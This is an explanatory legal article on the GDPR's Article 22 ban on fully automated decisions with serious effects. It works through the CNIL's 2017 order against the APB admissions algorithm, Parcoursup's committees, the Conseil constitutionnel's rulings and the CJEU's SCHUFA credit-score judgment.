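# Human supervision of AI decisions and the French ban on fully automated decisions with serious consequences

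## What the ban covers and what it allows

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, bars organisations from fully automating decisions that change a person's legal position, or affect them about as seriously, unless one of three exceptions applies. When an exception applies, the organisation must protect the person in other ways, usually by letting them bring the case before a human. The shorthand "the CNIL ban" comes from the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the authority that applies the rule in France.

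A refused loan shows why it can be difficult to tell what the ban covers. Suppose a woman applies online for €8,000 to replace her car. The bank's software computes a score meant to predict whether she will repay, and the score falls below the bank's minimum. In one case, the software emails her a refusal within seconds and no employee sees the file. In a second, the refusal first goes to a clerk, who has two hundred more to get through that day and clicks "confirm" without opening the file. In a third, the clerk opens the file, notices that a year of parental leave lowered her score, and considers granting the loan, which he has the power to do, but refuses because her other debts are too high.

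She gets the same letter each time, but legally the first two refusals are fully automated decisions and the third is not. Anyone applying the ban therefore has to work out which decisions need a human and what that human must do for the involvement to count.

### Whose ban it is

The French Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL, an independent administrative authority, and already limited what a machine could decide alone. The rule is now set out in Article 47 of that Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CNIL interprets and enforces. The CNIL handles complaints, advises the government on draft laws and inspects organisations, and a separate committee of its members can impose fines. *The CNIL in a nutshell* (CNIL, 2026) reports 20,150 complaints, 323 investigations and fines totalling €486.8 million for 2025, across the whole of data protection law. The CNIL also publishes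 recommendations, which it classes as soft law. A lender who departs from a recommendation breaks the law only if it also breaches a binding rule such as Article 22.

"Ban" is still a fair word for Article 22. In May 2026, the CNIL replied to twelve contributors who had commented on its draft rules for lenders. The reply, *Consultation publique sur le projet de recommandation concernant l'évaluation de la solvabilité* (2026), calls the article an "interdiction" while explaining which exceptions lenders may use. The legislator included those exceptions deliberately.

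Article 22 of the GDPR, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, words the ban as a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (2017, revised February 2018), which lawyers know as WP251, treats this as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything. Under this reading, a bank may not automate its refusals merely because no customer has objected. The guidelines come from the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body of national data protection regulators that the European Data Protection Board later replaced. They rely partly on recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble, which states that automated decisions should be possible in certain listed cases. This suggests that they are otherwise prohibited.

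The Board also reads Article 22 as a ban that applies without anyone having to invoke it, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in its report on automated decisions (FPF, 2022). The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this reading in a 2023 ruling on credit scores. The difference matters a great deal to the loan applicant, because she probably doesn't know whether a person read her file, and a right she had to invoke would do little for her.

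### The three conditions

Article 22 applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. If any of these conditions is missing, the article does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does.

Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about individuals, and it can happen without a decision being made about them. The guidelines describe a data broker who collects information about people, sorts them into market segments and sells the lists. The broker is profiling, but whether anyone also takes an Article 22 decision depends on the circumstances. A speeding fine based only on the camera's evidence is an automated decision without profiling, but it would involve profiling if the amount depended on the driver's habits over time.

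Software can also make a decision about candidates without formally rejecting them. The CNIL's *Ensuring individuals can fully exercise their rights* (2022), a checklist for organisations that use AI, gives the example of recruitment software that puts some CVs at the end of a queue too long for any human to check. The CNIL's *AI: ensuring GDPR compliance* notes that ranking applications so low that nobody has time to check them can amount to a fully automated decision, just as an outright rejection can.

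"Solely" is the hardest word in Article 22 to interpret. Read literally, it would mean that any human contact takes a decision outside the article, even a single click from the clerk with two hundred files. The Article 29 Working Party rejected that reading. Its guidance says that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result. The person must have the authority and competence to reach a different result, and should consider all the relevant data. This concern is older than the GDPR. In a written question to the government, *Question écrite n° 67500*, the French deputy Philippe Le Ray passed on a recommendation from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to confirm that human intervention must be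 real and not merely formal, because otherwise the prohibition has no effect.

A person can agree with the software and still make a human decision. The clerk in the third version reached the same result as the software, but his refusal counts as a human decision because he considered things the score left out and could have decided differently. An outsider cannot distinguish his refusal from his colleague's click. Under the guidelines, the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) should therefore record how far humans take part and at what stage. This record belongs in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The CNIL has since developed this into detailed criteria for lenders.

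### How serious the consequences must be

The GDPR does not define a "legal" or a "similarly significant" effect. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a decision has a legal effect when it affects someone's rights, such as the right to vote or to go to court, their legal status, or their rights under a contract. Any other effect must be about as significant as a legal one. Under the Working Party's guidelines, a decision may meet this threshold if it could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at worst, exclude people or discriminate against them. The Working Party acknowledges that the threshold is hard to define precisely and explains it mostly through examples.

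| Fully automated decision | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Cancelling a contract | Legal effect |
| Granting or refusing child or housing benefit | Legal effect |
| Refusing entry to a country, or citizenship | Legal effect |
| Deciding whether someone is eligible for credit | Can be similarly significant |
| Controlling access to health services | Can be similarly significant |
| Denying someone a job, or putting them at a serious disadvantage for it | Can be similarly significant |
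| Deciding on university admission | Can be similarly significant |
| Showing a mainstream fashion advert to women aged 25 to 35 around Brussels | Normally below the threshold |
| Repeatedly showing high-interest loan adverts to a person in financial trouble | May cross the threshold |
| Setting a personal price so high that it shuts the customer out | May cross the threshold |

Credit is the best-supported example in the second group, since recital 71 itself mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Advertising is the least settled, because the ban can cover a technique when it is used on one person but not on another. The regulators list the factors that may bring an advert under the ban: tracking people across websites and devices, going against their expectations, the way the advert is delivered, and using what the advertiser knows about their weaknesses.

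Another of their examples is a credit card company that lowers a customer's limit because of the behavior of other people who live in her area and shop in the same stores. The lower limit may affect her significantly even though she has done nothing differently.

Official explanations for the public are sometimes imprecise about the threshold. The European Commission's *Can I be subject to automated individual decision-making, including profiling?* suggests that processing can significantly affect people if it influences their circumstances, behaviour or choices. Read literally, that would include nearly every effective advert. The guidelines are more reliable because they require the influence itself to be significant.

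Article 22 applies regardless of how sophisticated the software is. It covers a one-line rule that rejects every applicant who earns less than a fixed sum, just as it does a machine-learning model.

### The exceptions and their price

An organisation may make a fully automated decision with serious consequences only if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person affected, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

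The contract exception applies only if automation is necessary, and it isn't necessary if another effective and less intrusive method exists. The Article 29 Working Party accepts that volume alone can make automation necessary, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and uses software to remove the irrelevant ones. The CNIL seems stricter about recruitment. It regards tools that reject or bury applications without human involvement as prohibited in principle, and allows them only in exceptional circumstances and with specific safeguards. The two positions are compatible, but the Working Party's example involves an extreme number of applications, so it may not support an employer who receives far fewer.

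Lending shows how the exceptions work in practice. In its May 2026 recommendation on credit, the CNIL (2026) accepts that a bank may let software alone grant or refuse a loan on either of two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the French consumer code, which will authorise this for consumer credit agreements signed from 20 November 2026. The second is the contract exception, which requires the bank to be able to show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. Banks have to rely on the contract exception for all loans until that date, and for home loans after it.

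The CNIL does not list consent among its grounds for lenders, which is unsurprising because an applicant has little freedom to refuse the bank she wants money from. One item on the CNIL checklist is whether people who decline an automated decision keep the same benefits and opportunities, and a bank that turned them away would not meet it.

Every exception requires safeguards. When the exception is contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must itself set out suitable safeguards, and the regulators expect them to include the same three rights.

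None of this is much use to people who do not know that software decided their case, or why. The GDPR therefore also requires the controller to tell them that the decision is fully automated, explain the logic involved and set out the likely consequences. The CNIL, citing a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice, points out that handing over a complex formula does not meet this duty. It suggests, among other things, a calculator in which applicants can change their income or expenses and see whether the result would have been different.

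The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data. To base a fully automated decision on what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as health, religious beliefs or political opinions, an organisation needs one of the three exceptions, suitable safeguards, and either the person's explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This limit affects banks because card payments to a clinic or a church can reveal sensitive data. The CNIL lets lenders sort an applicant's transactions into general types of income and spending, provided that the sorting does not reveal such data.

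The law is less settled for children. Recital 71 states that such decisions should not concern a child, but the article contains no such rule. The regulators concluded that these decisions are not absolutely prohibited, but advised organisations generally not to rely on the exceptions to make them about children.

### A human before the decision, or after it

Human involvement appears in two places in this scheme, and people often mix them up.

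Prior intervention happens before the organisation decides. In the guidelines' example, a bank considers a borrower's credit score for a mortgage, and its staff intervene meaningfully before the bank applies any decision to the borrower. That decision is not fully automated, so the bank does not need an exception. Review on request happens after the software has refused an applicant. That refusal is a fully automated decision, and a human looks at it again because the applicant asked.

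Advice to bank customers tends to cover only their right to a review. The European Commission gives the example of an online bank whose algorithm decides whether to grant a loan and at what interest rate, and explains that the customer may demand a review by a person. *Your bank refuses to give you a loan*, a page by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, for people who are told that "the system does not want", recommends asking for an explanation and, if need be, contesting the decision. This advice is sound, but it rests on the assumption that the bank was allowed to automate the decision. If no exception applies, offering an appeal does not make the automated decision lawful. The CNIL writes that human supervision "confirming or replacing the automated decision is necessary" in that case, and a person who confirms a decision without examining it does not provide that supervision.

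In practice, prior intervention and review on request differ mainly in how many decisions staff examine. Suppose a lender's software turns down 1,000 people in a month and 40 of them ask for a review. With prior intervention, staff examine all 1,000 files. With review on request, they examine only 40, and any errors in the other 960 go uncorrected. Some of those 960 people may not have understood that they could ask, which is presumably why the CNIL wants lenders to tell applicants about re-examination as soon as they receive the application, and not only in the refusal letter. Applicants should then be able to comment on their finances, in an interview if suitable. A bank without branches can hold the interview remotely.

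The reviewer's task is just as demanding when the review comes late in the process. The regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision, and to examine all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new the applicant has supplied.

### A decision path

The following order of questions works for most cases.

1. Does the organisation take a decision about a person? Rankings and queues count if nobody ever reaches the people at the bottom. If there is only a profile that no one acts on, Article 22 does not apply.
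2. Does the decision have a legal effect, or one of similar weight? If not, the organisation may automate it, subject to the rest of the GDPR.
3. Did a human with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result take part before the decision? If so, it is not fully automated and Article 22 does not apply.
4. If no such person took part, does a contract that makes automation necessary, an authorising law or explicit consent cover the decision? Without one of these, the organisation must bring in a human beforehand or stop. Sensitive data call for the additional ground as well.
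5. Can the person find out that software decided, obtain a human review, give their side and contest the result? An exception without these safeguards does not make the decision lawful.

The ban does not apply to the bank whose clerk read the file, so that bank can stop at the third question. The other two must go on to the fourth. The bank whose clerk only clicked is in the more awkward position. It believed a human had decided, so it has probably never looked for an exception or told the applicant that she could ask for a review.

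## University admissions: the CNIL's 2017 order against a decision by algorithm alone

France restricted automated decisions four decades before the GDPR applied. Article 2 of the 1978 Data Protection Act barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour on automated processing "giving a definition of the profile or personality" of the person concerned. Public authorities and companies could use such processing for these decisions, but not as their only basis.

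Parliament rewrote the rule in 2004 and 2018. The 2004 version, in Article 10, dropped the requirement that the decision assess behaviour. It applied to any decision with legal effects that rested solely on processing intended to define a person's profile or evaluate aspects of their personality. It exempted decisions that granted a person's request, and decisions about a contract if the person had had a chance to comment. The 2018 version, which adapted French law to the GDPR, added decisions that significantly affect a person without any legal effect. It also covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software builds a profile. Article 10 became Article 47 in a 2019 renumbering.

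The CNIL was working with the 2004 version when it examined how France allocated university places.

### How Admission Post-Bac ranked applicants

Admission Post-Bac (APB) was the website through which French school-leavers applied for higher education. It began in 2003 and covered the whole country from 2009, according to AFP's *Etudes supérieures* (2017). By 2017 it was processing the choices of almost 850,000 candidates, according to the report *Admission Post-Bac* (2017).

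The CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) sets out the procedure. Each candidate could list up to 24 choices in order of preference. Selective courses ranked their own applicants, and could use an APB module to take marks, CVs or interview results into account. Ordinary university degrees had no such power, because in law they are open to anyone who holds the baccalauréat, the school-leaving diploma. When one of these degrees had more applicants than places, APB ranked them as follows:

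1. It looked at the académie, or education district, to which the applicant belonged.
2. It then looked at how high the applicant had placed the course on their list.
3. It then considered the applicant's family situation.
4. If applicants were still level, it gave each a random number and ranked them by that.

A second algorithm then sent out offers in three rounds, with one offer per candidate in each round. Candidates could accept an offer, hold it while hoping for a course higher on their list, or refuse it.

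School marks did not affect this ranking. If two applicants from the same district had the same family situation and both put the same law degree first, the random number determined which of them ranked higher, even if the other had better grades.

The system had real advantages. The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French laws against the constitution, explained in its *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) that APB spared the administration an enormous clerical task, applied the same criteria to everyone and protected candidates from inconsistent assessments and favouritism. Café pédagogique, an education news site, remarked that the whole point of APB was to keep placements away from human arrangements. APB's defenders valued this lack of human discretion, but it also made the system unlawful.

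### What the CNIL found and ordered

The CNIL received a complaint in November 2016, and its inspectors visited the Toulouse engineering institute that ran the site in March 2017. Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then the CNIL's president, signed a formal notice to the higher education ministry on 30 August. The CNIL published it on 28 September.

The CNIL explained only briefly why the ban applied. Universities had no control over the ranking for non-selective courses, and an applicant whom APB ranked too low had no other way in. The ranking therefore had a legal effect, because it determined where people could enrol, and no human took part. The 2004 wording also required a profile, and the CNIL found one in the applicant's district, order of choices and family situation, although these details reveal little about personality. Under the 2018 wording, the CNIL would not need to find a profile.

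The CNIL also examined the ministry's response to a candidate who objected. The ministry said that the course had too many applicants and that it had applied the criteria in the education code. It did not reconsider the case in light of what the candidate had written, and it never mentioned an algorithm. APB thus provided no human intervention before a decision and no human review on request.

The CNIL gave the ministry three months to stop taking such decisions by automated processing alone and, in particular, to provide for human intervention that could take account of people's comments. The ministry also had to tell applicants how their data was used, explain how the ranking worked to those who asked, and add security terms to its contract with the institute. The notice carried no fine, but failure to comply could have led to one.

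Café pédagogique reported that the minister took the notice as confirmation that France had to "turn the page" on drawing lots. But the CNIL had objected because no human took part in the decision, and the procedure would have been equally unlawful if the software had separated tied applicants by their marks. Having an official draw the lots would have involved a human without adding any judgement. The Conseil d'État considered the lottery itself in December 2017. It held that no text or principle prohibited drawing lots, but that the education code's list of criteria was exhaustive, so the ministry could draw lots only exceptionally, to separate a limited number of candidates.

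That same month the CNIL published a report on algorithms and artificial intelligence, *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?"). It proposed two general principles, fairness towards users and continuing vigilance by those who design and use the systems. The report contributed to public debate but had no legal force. Parliament made the binding changes in 2018, replacing APB in March and rewriting the rule on automated decisions in June.

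### What Article 47 allows

Article 47 treats courts, companies and public authorities differently.

| Decision | Role that software may play |
|---|---|
| A court decision that assesses a person's behaviour | Processing intended to evaluate aspects of the person's personality may not serve as a basis at all |
| A decision by a company | Software may decide alone under the GDPR's contract or consent exception, with the GDPR's safeguards; the company must disclose the rules and main features of the processing on request, apart from legally protected secrets |
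| An administrative decision about an individual | Software may decide alone if the authority meets the conditions described below |
| A decision on an administrative appeal | Software may never decide alone |

The rule for courts is stricter because it lacks the word "sole". Under the rules in the other rows, a human who takes a meaningful part in the decision is enough to avoid a breach. A judge who weighed a personality score along with everything else would still breach the rule for courts if the score formed part of the basis for the decision. The rule covers only programs that evaluate personality, so a judge may rely on one that calculates the interest on a debt, but not on a score that predicts reoffending from a defendant's character traits.

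For administrative decisions, France used the GDPR exception that lets national law authorise automation. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, or the decision is void. The software may not process sensitive data. The person must be able to appeal to the administration, and the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain how it handled the case.

An amendment in the Sénat would have narrowed the exception, allowing software to decide alone only when it strictly applied legal rules to facts that the administration had established in some other way. A program could have calculated a grant from a verified income, for instance, but could not have judged whether an applicant deserved one. The law that Parliament passed contains no such limit, so the exception can also cover software that assesses people.

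### Why the algorithm may not rewrite its own rules

A group of senators challenged the bill before it became law. They argued that an authority would give up its duty to consider each case if it let an algorithm decide. They were particularly worried about self-learning algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply. An authority using one, they argued, might not know which rules had produced its decisions and would in effect give a machine the power to make regulations.

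The Conseil constitutionnel rejected the challenge in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). Under the law, it held, the administration may use an algorithm alone to assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that the controller has defined in advance, and those rules must follow existing law. The administration therefore keeps all of its rule-making power.

People can ask for the main features of the algorithm, and the ruling makes this duty to inform stricter. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, such as one concerning national defence or public security, it must involve a human rather than let the algorithm decide alone.

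An official deciding an appeal also must not rely exclusively on the algorithm. The authority therefore cannot answer a complaint by running the same program again, which is roughly what APB applicants had experienced. If the case goes to court, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

The restriction on self-revising algorithms comes from the duty to keep control. Parliament had strengthened that duty through *Amendement n° CL237* by the bill's rapporteur, Forteza (2018), which required the controller to be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the processing to them. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation of the controller" may not be the sole basis of an administrative decision, because a controller cannot explain rules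 that have changed without its knowledge.

This does not ban machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples rather than from programmers. Suppose a ministry wants software alone to award hardship grants to students. It trains a model on past awards, tests and approves it, and leaves it unchanged while it is in use. This part of the ruling does not exclude the model, because the model does not revise its own rules. The ministry may also retrain the model every year if officials check and approve each new version, but it may not use a model that adjusts itself after every award without anyone examining the changes.

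The Conseil's 2020 commentary summarises the ruling as excluding "self-learning algorithms" before quoting the sentence about control and validation. That sentence is narrower than the summary, and it takes precedence because it is the ruling's own wording.

A ministry that uses a fixed model can still fail its duty to explain, and in practice this may be the harder requirement to meet. A points table is easy to explain to a rejected student, but if a model combines hundreds of variables in ways that its developers cannot trace, the ministry may be unable to tell her how it reached her result. It is also unclear whether rules that a model found in old data count as "defined in advance" by the controller. A ministry that tests and approves a fixed model could argue that it has adopted those rules as its own, but the ruling does not address this.

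University admissions do not have to meet these conditions, because the government chose to put people in charge of the decisions.

### Committees, and their spreadsheets

The law of 8 March 2018 replaced APB with Parcoursup. Candidates now normally list up to ten choices without ranking them, and each course receives their files. If a non-selective course has too many applicants, the head of the institution decides who may enrol by comparing each candidate's plans, earlier studies and skills with what the course requires. A committee that examines applications (*commission d'examen des vœux*) sets the detailed criteria and proposes an answer for each candidate. A non-selective course may accept candidates or put them on a waiting list, but may not reject them outright. In Le Monde's *Parcoursup le secret des délibérations sera maintenu* (2018), the justice minister put the number of committees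 in the first year at about 13,000.

A national algorithm still orders the offers, starting from each course's ranking of applicants and adjusting it for quotas, such as a minimum share of scholarship holders and a maximum share of applicants from other districts. The head of the education district can step in for candidates who have received no offer, or whose health, disability or family responsibilities justify reviewing their application again.

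The ranking of candidates moved from one national program to thousands of local procedures, many of which also use software. The ministry supplies a spreadsheet with a row for each candidate. Some columns hold school and exam marks, which the committee weights, and others hold the assessment written by the candidate's own school. The committee must fill in one column with its own mark after examining the file. Committee members can also raise other marks by hand, and the tool keeps a brief comment each time. Half of all courses used the spreadsheet in 2019, according to a report by Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee that the Conseil constitutionnel cites.

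The effect of the compulsory human mark depends on its weight. Suppose a course gives school marks a weight of 8, the school's assessment 1 and the committee's mark 1. One candidate has 15 out of 20 for school marks and 12 for each of the other two, for an average of 14.4. Another has 13 for school marks, 16 for her school's assessment and the full 20 from the committee, but she ranks lower with an average of 14.0. Unless the committee also raises another of her marks, its high opinion of her file does not change the order of the two candidates.

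### Did people judge the applications?

The ethics committee, by then chaired by Falque-Pierrotin, who had signed the notice against APB, thought critics had misunderstood the spreadsheets. In its January 2020 report, the committee called the term "local algorithms" a misnomer. It argued that juries had used spreadsheets for as long as spreadsheets had existed, and that these produced only a preliminary ranking, which set the order in which members read the files. The law required members to examine each file individually.

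A month later, a less reassuring report from the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, found that the committees were increasingly using the tool to automate a first sorting of candidates, and that their settings did not always match the expectations they had published. They also rarely took account of the statement in which candidates explain their plans, according to AEF info's *Parcoursup : la Cour des comptes recommande de rendre publics les critères* (2020). This matters because institutions are supposed by law to consider those plans, and the statement is the part of the file that a spreadsheet handles worst.

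The auditors wanted the institutions to publish their local algorithms, which the government had resisted since 2018. Nicole Belloubet, then justice minister, told Parliament that publication would expose the teachers' deliberations. Le Monde reported her warning that courses would then either apply the tool mechanically, without discussing the substance, or stop using it. In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the ministry argued that Parcoursup had been more transparent than APB from the start, since every course has to publish what it expects of students and its general criteria. Rejected candidates can also ask for the detailed criteria and the academic reasons for the decision. The university presidents' conference added that families could trust the women and men on the juries, according to AEF info (2020).

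In January 2019, the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, had already identified a weak point in Belloubet's argument. Publishing the criteria and their weights reveals how a committee assesses candidates in general, but not what its members said about any one of them. Trust in the jurors also does not resolve the auditors' doubt about how much of the work the jurors were doing.

In April 2020, in a case brought by the student union UNEF, the Conseil constitutionnel held that Parcoursup decisions are not fully automated. Institutions do not have to use an algorithm, and if they use one, the committee and then the head of the institution must still assess the candidate's merits. However, the Conseil constitutionnel was interpreting the statute, and a statute's requirements are weak evidence of how committee members handled two thousand files in a few weeks. It also required each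 institution to publish its criteria once admissions are over and to state how far it used algorithms.

Having a human make the decision also reduced what candidates could find out. The 2018 law exempted the committees from the general duty to disclose algorithms behind individual decisions. The CNIL recommended that institutions explain the logic of their tools to candidates after the decision, but this was voluntary because the GDPR requires such an explanation only for fully automated decisions. If a committee merely approves its spreadsheet's ranking, candidates get neither a human judgement nor the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

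Later evidence supports the auditors' report. Gilles Roussel, who chaired the ethics committee by 2024, complained in News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024) that many possible improvements in transparency had not been made. In 2026 a fact-finding mission of the Assemblée nationale reported that committees facing hundreds or thousands of applications generally use local algorithms, including for pre-selection, and that their ranking methods often go beyond the published criteria. AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026) reports that the mission's two members proposed a database of these algorithms and wanted courses to state at what stage they take each criterion into account.

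The reform clearly made a human responsible for each course's decisions, but it probably did not ensure that someone read every candidate's file. Some committees may use the spreadsheet just as the ethics committee described, and the auditors' findings do not show how many do not. Setting the weights is not a substitute for reading the files. People chose APB's criteria too, and the CNIL still found that its decisions were automated, because nobody considered the individual applicant.

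The committees' records could help settle the matter. The comments stored in the tool would show how often members changed a mark by hand, and comparing the preliminary and final rankings would give an approximate override rate. The lowest-ranked files deserve the closest look, because if a spreadsheet places a candidate so low that no member opens her file, the decision about her may be fully automated, as with the unread CVs in the CNIL's recruitment example.

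## Credit scores: the SCHUFA ruling on who takes the decision

One ministry was responsible for the whole French university admissions procedure, but lending is often divided between two companies, where one computes a credit score and the other refuses the loan. In 2021 a German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, whether the company that computes the score is itself taking a decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA ruling after the scoring company, the CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that it is, if the lender draws strongly on the score. This was the Court's first judgment interpreting Article 22.

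### One company's score, another company's refusal

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells businesses how creditworthy people are. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's repayment record to predict whether that person will repay.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the details it had used and the weight it gave to each, because it regarded these as trade secrets. German law seemed to support this defence. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA (C-634/21)* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) cites a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted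 it. SCHUFA also said that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whom to lend to.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and she then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a problem with SCHUFA's position that only the lender takes a decision. If that were right, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might owe her one but could not provide it, because it does not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

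SCHUFA argued that the CJEU should not answer the question. It said a court could check only whether the commissioner had dealt with the complaint properly. It also said the dispute no longer needed resolving, because it had given OQ enough information and had erased the score. The CJEU replied that national courts review a commissioner's decisions on complaints in full, and that the Wiesbaden judges could not assess this one without knowing whether Article 22 applied.

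### Why the score counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect people even without changing their legal position, and recital 71 adds that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the result of a creditworthiness calculation can be a decision.

The judges devoted one paragraph to whether the decision was "solely" automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the German court had already described it as automated in its question. The judges looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score, so they never examined what the lender's staff had done with OQ's file.

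The CJEU relied mainly on the score's effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Based on that finding, the CJEU held that the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit and significantly affects the applicant, so producing the score is itself a decision, even though the bank issues the refusal.

The CJEU saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would then not need to meet one of the article's exceptions or provide its safeguards, although its score settled nearly every case. It would also owe the applicant no explanation, as the Wiesbaden judges had feared.

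De Cooman and Dejaer find this reasoning convoluted because the Court merges two conditions. If whatever has a serious effect on a person is a decision, requiring a "decision" adds little to requiring a serious effect. They accept that the approach solves a practical problem. Drawing on work by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, they describe software that informs a human decision-maker, software that selects which cases reach one, and software that combines several people's judgements. In each arrangement, a lawyer could place the decision at the automated step or at the later step that directly affects the person. Human discretion at the later step is a reason to place the decision there. The CJEU's answer depends on how much the lender relies on the score in practice.

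The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. A credit score that counts as a decision can still be lawful, but only under one of the three exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court had considered only authorisation by national law. It doubted that the German provision qualified, because that provision regulates only the use of scores, not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German judges, but warned that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of Article 22 without a valid legal basis.

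Scoring companies could also try to rely on the contract exception. It refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which might include the borrower's contract with the bank. The court did not address this argument, and the scoring company would still have to show that the contract made an automated score necessary.

### A prohibition or a right to object

The ruling also settled the older dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object. The CJEU, like the Article 29 Working Party, read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

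De Cooman and Dejaer set out the arguments on both sides.

| Evidence | For a right to object | For a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Article 22 uses the word "right", whereas the directive on police data, adopted on the same day, says that such decisions are prohibited | A right not to be subject to something implies a duty on others not to impose it |
| Place in the GDPR | The article stands in the chapter on individuals' rights | That chapter also contains duties for controllers, and the rights to object have their own article |
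| The consent exception | | Someone who agrees to automation would simply not object, so a right to object would need no such exception |
| Duty to inform people | The GDPR requires controllers to tell people about decisions covered by Article 22(1), which would be odd if that paragraph banned them | The duty also has to cover decisions that an exception permits, or people could not contest them |
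| History | The 1995 directive used similar wording, and many lawyers read it as a right | The 1995 directive had no consent exception, and the final GDPR dropped the European Parliament's proposed right to object to profiling |

Before the GDPR, national laws also differed. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland had introduced prohibitions, the United Kingdom had introduced a right, and Italy had combined the two.

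The consent exception is probably the best textual argument for a prohibition. The duty to inform is the best argument against one, but it has a fairly simple answer. Article 22(1) describes a kind of decision, and a decision is still of that kind when an exception allows it. De Cooman and Dejaer argue that only a prohibition can counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

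The result did not surprise them, but they regret that the Court gave so little justification for it. The judges relied on the list of exceptions and on recital 71, and did not answer the argument about the duty to inform. The debate could matter again because there are now proposals to reword Article 22.

### A test that the judgment does not contain

Some readers attribute more to the ruling than the Court said. According to *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note on AI agents by France's council for AI and digital affairs (CIANum) on the CNIL's website, the CJEU held in SCHUFA that human intervention must be real and effective and must influence the final decision. On this reading, purely formal or automatic approval is not enough.

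The judgment does not support this. Apart from passages that quote legislation in full, it mentions human intervention three times, and none of these mentions describes what a human must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. One repeats recital 71's example of online recruitment without human intervention. The other two concern a person's right to obtain human intervention as a safeguard when an exception permits automation.

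The standard is sound and closely resembles the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines. But the guidelines are advisory, whereas a CJEU judgment binds national courts. A lawyer who wants to show that a clerk's click does not count as human involvement should therefore cite the guidelines, and can use SCHUFA only as indirect support. The ruling does suggest that a lender cannot take a score outside the ban on automated decisions merely by giving an employee the final say, if nearly everyone with a low score is still refused. This point concerns outcomes and leaves open how carefully the employee has to work.

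### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court set no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on the score. The judgment uses "draws strongly", "determining role" and "in almost all cases", which do not mean quite the same thing. The French version of "draws strongly" is *de manière déterminante*, which is closer to "decisively". De Cooman and Dejaer go further, summarising the ruling as covering lenders that rely exclusively or almost exclusively on the score.

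The Court's Advocate General, whose opinion does not bind the judges, had proposed another condition. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that he wrote of a lender that draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". The Court's answer does not include those words, so a single refusal based on a score might be enough. However, the finding that banks refuse in almost all cases is itself about consistent practice.

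Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does. Suppose two banks buy the same score, set the same minimum and each receive 1,000 applications below it. The first bank lends to 10 of these applicants. The second checks payslips and existing debts, and lends to 350. The score clearly plays a determining role at the first bank and probably does not at the second, but it is hard to say whether it would at a bank that lent to 100.

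The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure, because staff who examine every file might still refuse 95% of low scorers if the score predicts defaults well. The bank would then have to rely on its records to show that staff were involved. OQ's case concerned only low scores. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score but studies the remaining applications closely, the score may determine those refusals but not which of the other applicants get a loan.

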